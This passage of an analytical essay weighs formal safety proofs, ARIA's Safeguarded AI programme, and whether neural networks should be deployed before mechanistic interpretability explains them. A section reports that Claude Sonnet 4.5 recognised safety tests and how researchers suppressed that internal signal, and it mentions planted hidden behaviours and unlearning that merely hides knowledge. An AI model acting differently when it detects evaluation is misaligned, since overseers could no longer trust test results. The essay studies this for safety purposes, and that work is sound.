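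A narrower specification avoids the need for the simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences, engineers can verify the comparison without a model of the body. But such a machine would still fill an order for a dangerous virus that is not on the list. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking whether any given sequence could be used to harm people, and Dickson's objection is strong against that version.

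Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data needed to start such a simulation. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Safety proofs don't need exact starting data. In reachability analysis, engineers who know less can start from a larger set of states, which for a car means adding a few metres of margin. In a system that amplifies small differences, however, the set of possible outcomes soon includes both safe and disastrous ones, so no action can be proven safe. Inexact starting data therefore rules out safety proofs for most questions about how people will respond to what an AI tells them, but not for every physical system.

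#### Whether dangerous AI implies a good world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while a verifier has to predict the results of every action it approves. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

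They add that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for the approach. If a developer states the model's assumption that pedestrians move no faster than 3 metres per second, a regulator can object that some people run faster.

### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the amount of work proofs required was a serious objection too. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

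Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon change this. In 2026, AI systems settled major mathematical problems with proofs that a computer can check. They can also verify software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, for which general-purpose models wrote verified code 82%, 44% or 27% of the time, depending on the proof language. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small checking program can confirm every step.

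A mathematical problem, however, is already precisely specified, and no measurement can show that its assumptions are false. For software, people have to choose what to prove, and they can choose badly. Ammann describes how a team used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is valuable, but a program that doesn't compress files at all also has it, so anyone who wants smaller files has to specify that too.

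For physical systems, people also need a model of the system. Dickson predicted that AI would not greatly improve these models until it was too late, and AI's progress in mathematics does little to refute this. AI can write candidate models and specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to use it for both. A program can check a proof in seconds, but testing a model of tyre grip requires driving a car on a wet road. Testing a model of how people react to persuasion could itself do harm.

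Faster proofs help indirectly. If a proof takes minutes instead of months, engineers can repeat it for many versions of the model, with different loads, delays and road surfaces, to find out which assumptions matter and then measure those more carefully. This is useful for cars and drones, where engineers already know roughly what to vary.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model. Under the original plan, teams would build the mathematical tools, train AI to use them, and apply the result to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

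ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million training project. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the physical applications and now concentrates on cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

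By late 2026, the programme had produced theory and preparatory studies, and its open-source toolkit was still being built. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In one application study, a team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. In another, the University of Oxford (2025) planned to use probabilistic models to check AI systems that analyse business processes. ARIA has not announced any physical system running under one of the programme's guarantees.

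ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* programme page announces eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals specified eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and independent attackers then try to break it for a week. The earliest start was September 2026, so no team can have completed more than one cycle by early December.

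ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains that the attackers are there because a specification may be incomplete or omit a real route of attack. There is good evidence that verified software can withstand such tests. In an earlier American military programme, expert attackers failed to break the verified flight-control software of a crewed helicopter. That result concerns hacking, so it doesn't show that the helicopter flies safely in a storm.

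The move to cybersecurity makes sense because software is much easier to model than a power grid or a person. Its state consists of bits, and its rules are the instructions the processor executes. Even there, ARIA limits its claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer, which it estimates account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Most of the remaining cost comes from attacks that deceive people or compromise suppliers, which a proof about the code does not cover.

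## Whether deployment should wait for mechanistic explanations

A safety filter can keep a robot away from a wall even if nobody knows how the robot's steering network works. The same goes for a planner with a conformal margin or a landing system with a perception contract. Their designers need to know how large the network's errors can be, but not what causes them. People disagree about whether knowing the size of the errors is enough when lives depend on the network.

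Few people think a network should be deployed only once researchers can explain it completely. That rule would take Waymo's cars off the road, although they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, simulated a similar delay. It found that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. But the simulations assume that the cars are 10% safer, and the disagreement over deployment is about what evidence can establish that.

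A more common view is that an error bound would be enough, but engineers cannot get a good enough one without some explanation of the network. One can test this view by looking for failures that a bound on the output would not cover but an explanation would reveal.

### The argument that good bounds need explanations

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many safety-critical applications do without AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. This fits language models well, but it was too sweeping for specialised networks even in 2025, when driverless taxis already carried passengers. Amodei expects that a better understanding of networks' internals would help to bound their possible errors. He considers total ignorance of how very powerful systems work unacceptable, but he does not ask for deployment to wait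 strictly for explanations. He also opposes a legal duty to examine systems' internals, because the methods are too immature for a law to specify.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that to predict what a network will do with a new image, engineers need to know how its parts work together. Testing cannot rule out a surprising failure, because a camera can produce far more images than anyone can test. Many existing tools explain a single decision, for example by highlighting the pixels that influenced it most, but this doesn't tell engineers how the network will handle the next image.

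Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The researchers also found neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explains the mistake and predicts similar ones with other labels. A weapons scanner with the same weakness might miss a gun labeled with the name of a harmless object.

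The example is good evidence that engineers can learn from an explanation what to test. The explanation doesn't provide an error bound, and to get one, someone still has to photograph labelled objects and count the mistakes. Anyone who had thought of labels could have run that test without looking inside the network. But people often don't think of the right condition, and a perception contract based on brightness and sun angle doesn't protect against the conditions they miss.

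An explanation can also tighten a proven bound. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained small networks to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but even four numbers between 0 and 63 allow 16.8 million inputs. A proof that uses an account of how the network finds the largest number can skip most of them. They compared 102 ways of building such proofs and found that more faithful accounts gave tighter limits.

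This directly supports Amodei's expectation, though only for tiny networks with a trivial task. Where an explanation ignored small irregularities in the weights, the proof had to assume their worst possible effect. These allowances added up, much as they do in interval propagation, and would probably add up to far more in a large network.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to use a network's internals to estimate failure rates too low to measure by testing.

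A detector might miss a pedestrian only when two internal signals are both weak, one for the shape of a body and one for its movement. If each signal is weak in one of 10,000 encounters, engineers can measure both rates with a few hundred thousand encounters. If the signals are also independent, both are weak in one of 100 million encounters, a rate that would take 300 million encounters to show by counting failures. But if fog weakens both signals, the detector could miss as many as one pedestrian in 10,000. Engineers have to know what each signal depends on to justify multiplying the two rates, and a mechanistic explanation could tell them.

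Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods of this kind for the centre in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They gave small language models random text from a known distribution and estimated the probability of outputs that occur for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. One method splits the network's final internal values into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can recombine 65,536 samples into over four billion pairs.

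This method did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still, without requiring an explanation of how the network works. Importance sampling favours inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the bias. The results are encouraging for estimating rare failures, but they do not show that explanations are the best way to do it.

Wu and Hilton also knew the exact distribution of their inputs. Nobody knows the exact distribution of traffic situations, such as how often a child runs out from behind a parked van in fog. Even a perfect method for analysing the network would therefore give a failure rate only for an assumed mix of situations, which engineers would have to check against real traffic.

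### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand from the start. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation added afterwards must differ from the network somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere could replace it. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. Kästner and Crook share her criticism of existing explanation tools but conclude that researchers should study the networks more thoroughly.

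One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It consists of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have used. When a simple model is about as accurate as an opaque one, there is little reason to accept the opaque model or to spend years explaining it.

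The approach works best if the inputs already have a meaning, like age or speed, which a single pixel does not. In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that point to similar parts of training images. A person can then see that the classifier matched one bird's wing with another's, but a neural network still computes how similar they are.

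In a vehicle, Rudin's advice is therefore easier to follow for control than for perception. A braking rule based on speed, distance and deceleration is an interpretable model. On the nano-drone benchmark, the learned correction added almost nothing to the physical model, so the physical model alone would have been the better choice.

### Relying on measured performance

Mitra told Quanta Magazine that his group can prove limits on the uncertainty of a network's output without knowing exactly how the network produces it. Carlone added that perception only has to be good enough not to endanger anyone. Margineantu said the weak point of this approach is establishing how uncertain the estimates really are. In his experience, most errors happen when people think they know something but are wrong. People can make this mistake about an explanation as well as an error bound.

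In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses examples from medicine to defend relying on results without a mechanistic explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, which John Vane discovered in 1971. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, though researchers are still unsure why it works. London argues that medical AI should likewise have to be proven accurate for a particular task, and that doctors should use it only for that task.

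A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Over an average follow-up of about ten months, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo.

#### Whether the medicine analogy survives distribution shift

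The analogy becomes weaker when conditions change. Terfenadine, an allergy drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985 and was safe for most people. Doctors later found that it could cause a dangerous heart rhythm in patients who also took certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics. Trials of terfenadine alone could not have revealed this interaction. Once researchers discovered that these medicines block the enzyme that breaks terfenadine down, they could predict which other substances would be dangerous with it, including grapefruit juice, even when nobody had tested the combination.

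A driving network and its surroundings change more often than a drug does. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899, but a developer may retrain a network several times a year, and each version is in effect a new drug. A flaw in a network can also affect a whole fleet at once, for example on the first day of snow, whereas a drug's side effects tend to appear in different patients at different times.

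Medicine also tolerates higher failure rates than driving does. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a serious reaction, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of such reactions. A patient who needs the drug may accept that risk, but pedestrians have not consented to the risk from cars and encounter many of them every day.

London's argument therefore supports using a network under tested conditions but offers little support for using it elsewhere. Engineers do have an advantage over doctors, who can't take back a pill once a patient has swallowed it. A monitor can detect that a car has left its tested conditions and hand over to a fallback controller before anyone is hurt.

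*The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks with steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines from 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Safety valves limited the pressure in a boiler without any theory of heat, much as a safety filter limits a network's commands. Boiler explosions still killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. To prevent them, engineers had to learn how strong the boiler's plates were and how they corroded, but they did not need to understand everything about the engine.

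#### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have used learned predictors because of their track record. In June 2025, Google DeepMind and the US National Hurricane Center announced a partnership to test the company's AI model alongside the center's existing tools. In that year's Atlantic hurricane season, DeepMind's model was among the most accurate at predicting storm paths.

The forecasters started using the network without waiting for an explanation of it. They compare its output with physical models, which solve equations for the movement of air and heat, and a person issues the official forecast. They can also build up a record easily, because they make a new prediction every six hours during a storm and know within five days how many kilometres it was off. The center's traditional forecast cone resembles a conformal region, since it is sized to cover about two thirds of the errors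 from the previous five years.

A network's good forecasting record is weak evidence that it can forecast a storm unlike any before. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a different weather network without any category 3 to 5 storms, and it badly underestimated category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast some of that region's strongest storms because it had learned from similar ones elsewhere. Forecasters therefore have good reason to keep running physical models in case of an unprecedented storm.

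The record and the physics are also not fully independent, because physical models helped reconstruct the past weather on which DeepMind's network was trained. And when a car has half a second to brake, a human expert has no time to compare several predictions.

### What an explanation would leave out

An explanation of the network can help only with the network's share of the error. Let $g(x)$ be the best prediction of a pedestrian's position that anyone could make from the sensor data $x$. If $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction and $y$ is her true position, then

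$$|y-\hat{y}| \le |y-g(x)| + |g(x)-\hat{y}|.$$

The first term comes from events in the world, such as her sudden decision to turn round, and the second from the network's mistakes. If the first can reach 0.4 metres and the second 0.1, the error bound is 0.5 metres. Even if an explanation helped engineers remove all of the network's mistakes, the bound would still be 0.4 metres, and the car would have to drive almost as cautiously as before. The explanation would also give them no information about wet leaves on the road or a worn brake. The network has seen few examples of children on scooters, so for them the second term may be the larger of the two, and an explanation could then help much more.

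Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that short explanations leave out the cases that matter most. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work only with a short description, perhaps a paragraph. Much of the model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A short description has to omit these situations, which often include dangerous failures.

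Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns occur many times within a network, so researchers don't have to describe every parameter. In the image classifier InceptionV1, more than 50,000 parameters are involved in detecting curves, but the algorithm they carry out together takes only a few sentences to describe. This is a fair reply for curve detection, but it is less convincing for the later steps, in which a network has to classify a half-hidden shape as a child or a bin bag.

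The objection also applies to explicit models, which leave out the wind or the flexing of a tyre. Engineers handle such omissions by bounding the error they cause. If engineers could prove that a network's output never differs from a simple description by more than 0.1 metres, they could use the description safely by adding 0.1 metres to the safety margin. Researchers who study networks' internals seldom give such a bound, and usually report how well a description fits on average. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection therefore holds for most current explanations, but it would not apply to one with a proven bound.

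### Systems that can recognise a test

An error bound measured from tests is reliable only if the system works the same way in real use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this condition with software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only while the tests lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

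Such a difference can arise in a language model without anyone programming it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of networks, describes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful tendencies. The model appeared to have none, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal values for text about being in a test and for text about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. This made the model treat the tests more like real use, and the results became informative again.

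More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because if a system fails only outside tests, a million successful tests bound its failure rate in tests and give no information about its failure rate in use. This is the clearest case in which a bound on the output can be worthless and inspecting the system's internals helps. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

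Anthropic's researchers, however, needed only one internal difference and a way to subtract it, not a complete explanation. Such a method can reveal that tests are misleading, but it cannot easily show that they are sound, because researchers who find no sign of test recognition may have looked in the wrong place.

The problem is much smaller for a network that estimates a car's position. Its training rewards only accuracy, so it does not reinforce behaving differently in tests. The network may still be more accurate on a test track than in a town because the track has cleaner markings, but this is ordinary distribution shift. Developers can check for it by recording the network's errors on real journeys, as the researchers did with the diesel cars.

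### How far the research has come

If deployment had to wait for mechanistic explanations, the delay would depend on how quickly researchers can produce them. Researchers first looked for the meaning of individual neurons, but found that many responded to seemingly unrelated things. They attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in 2023, are additional networks meant to separate these concepts by describing a model's internal values as a combination of a few "features". Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more.

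*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the disappointment that followed. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott list further setbacks. For example, one method of highlighting important pixels produced almost the same images after researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a 70-billion-parameter language model. Those neurons performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

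In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress directly. Nanda explains that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected reasons for a model's behaviour, but they did worse than much simpler tools at detecting a concept that researchers could already name.

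#### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition, an idea he had helped to establish, had been largely a mistake. A famous neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars turns out to detect V-shapes. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

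Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses one includes. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but objects to treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

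Nanda doubts that readable neurons will fully explain a model. A neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something dangerous in combination with another. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda also thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

Other studies support part of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking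 tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable. Keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised the model's average prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models under the same limit on loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the amount to explain still grows with size, since the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest.

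The average loss is also the wrong measure for safety, because a rise of 2.9% could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions in a few rare situations. Anyone arguing that the system is safe would need to know which of these had happened.

#### Partial tools

Readable neurons already have practical uses. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to help find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Most methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge turned out to hide it instead, which a developer who tested only the model's answers could easily have missed.

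Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. The company also needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support the company's monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

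In 2025 Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027. Tools that give only partial explanations could still achieve this. But two of the largest research teams no longer prioritize complete explanations, so a rule that required them would postpone deployment indefinitely.

### Which systems should wait

Engineers have little reason to wait for a mechanistic explanation if a network has a narrow task and they can model the plant. Neural-Fly's network helps predict a force, and engineers can measure its error in newtons and cap its output. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough for verifiers to check a property for every input in a region. If a few readable rules are just as accurate as a network, engineers should use the rules instead, as Rudin recommends.

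For cameras on cars and aircraft, an error bound is reliable only in conditions like those in the calibration data. Partial explanations of the network are valuable because they can suggest conditions that nobody has thought to test. But deployment need not depend on them if a different kind of sensor and a fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe when the network fails. If a developer can show only that 90% of estimates are accurate enough, the system should not be deployed yet, but a second sensor would probably make it safe sooner than an explanation of the network would.

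The argument for waiting is much stronger for general-purpose systems whose actions people can't undo. They have no adequate model of their surroundings and often no true value to compare an output with, and they may behave differently in tests. Kästner and Crook suggest that society could require some degree of mechanistic explanation before adopting such technologies, which would also give slow political processes time to react. The requirement would have to specify something researchers can deliver, such as evidence from a model's internals that it behaves the same way outside tests. Without that evidence, a general-purpose model could still propose commands to a vehicle with a proven safety filter, but it should not have sole control over anything that can kill people.
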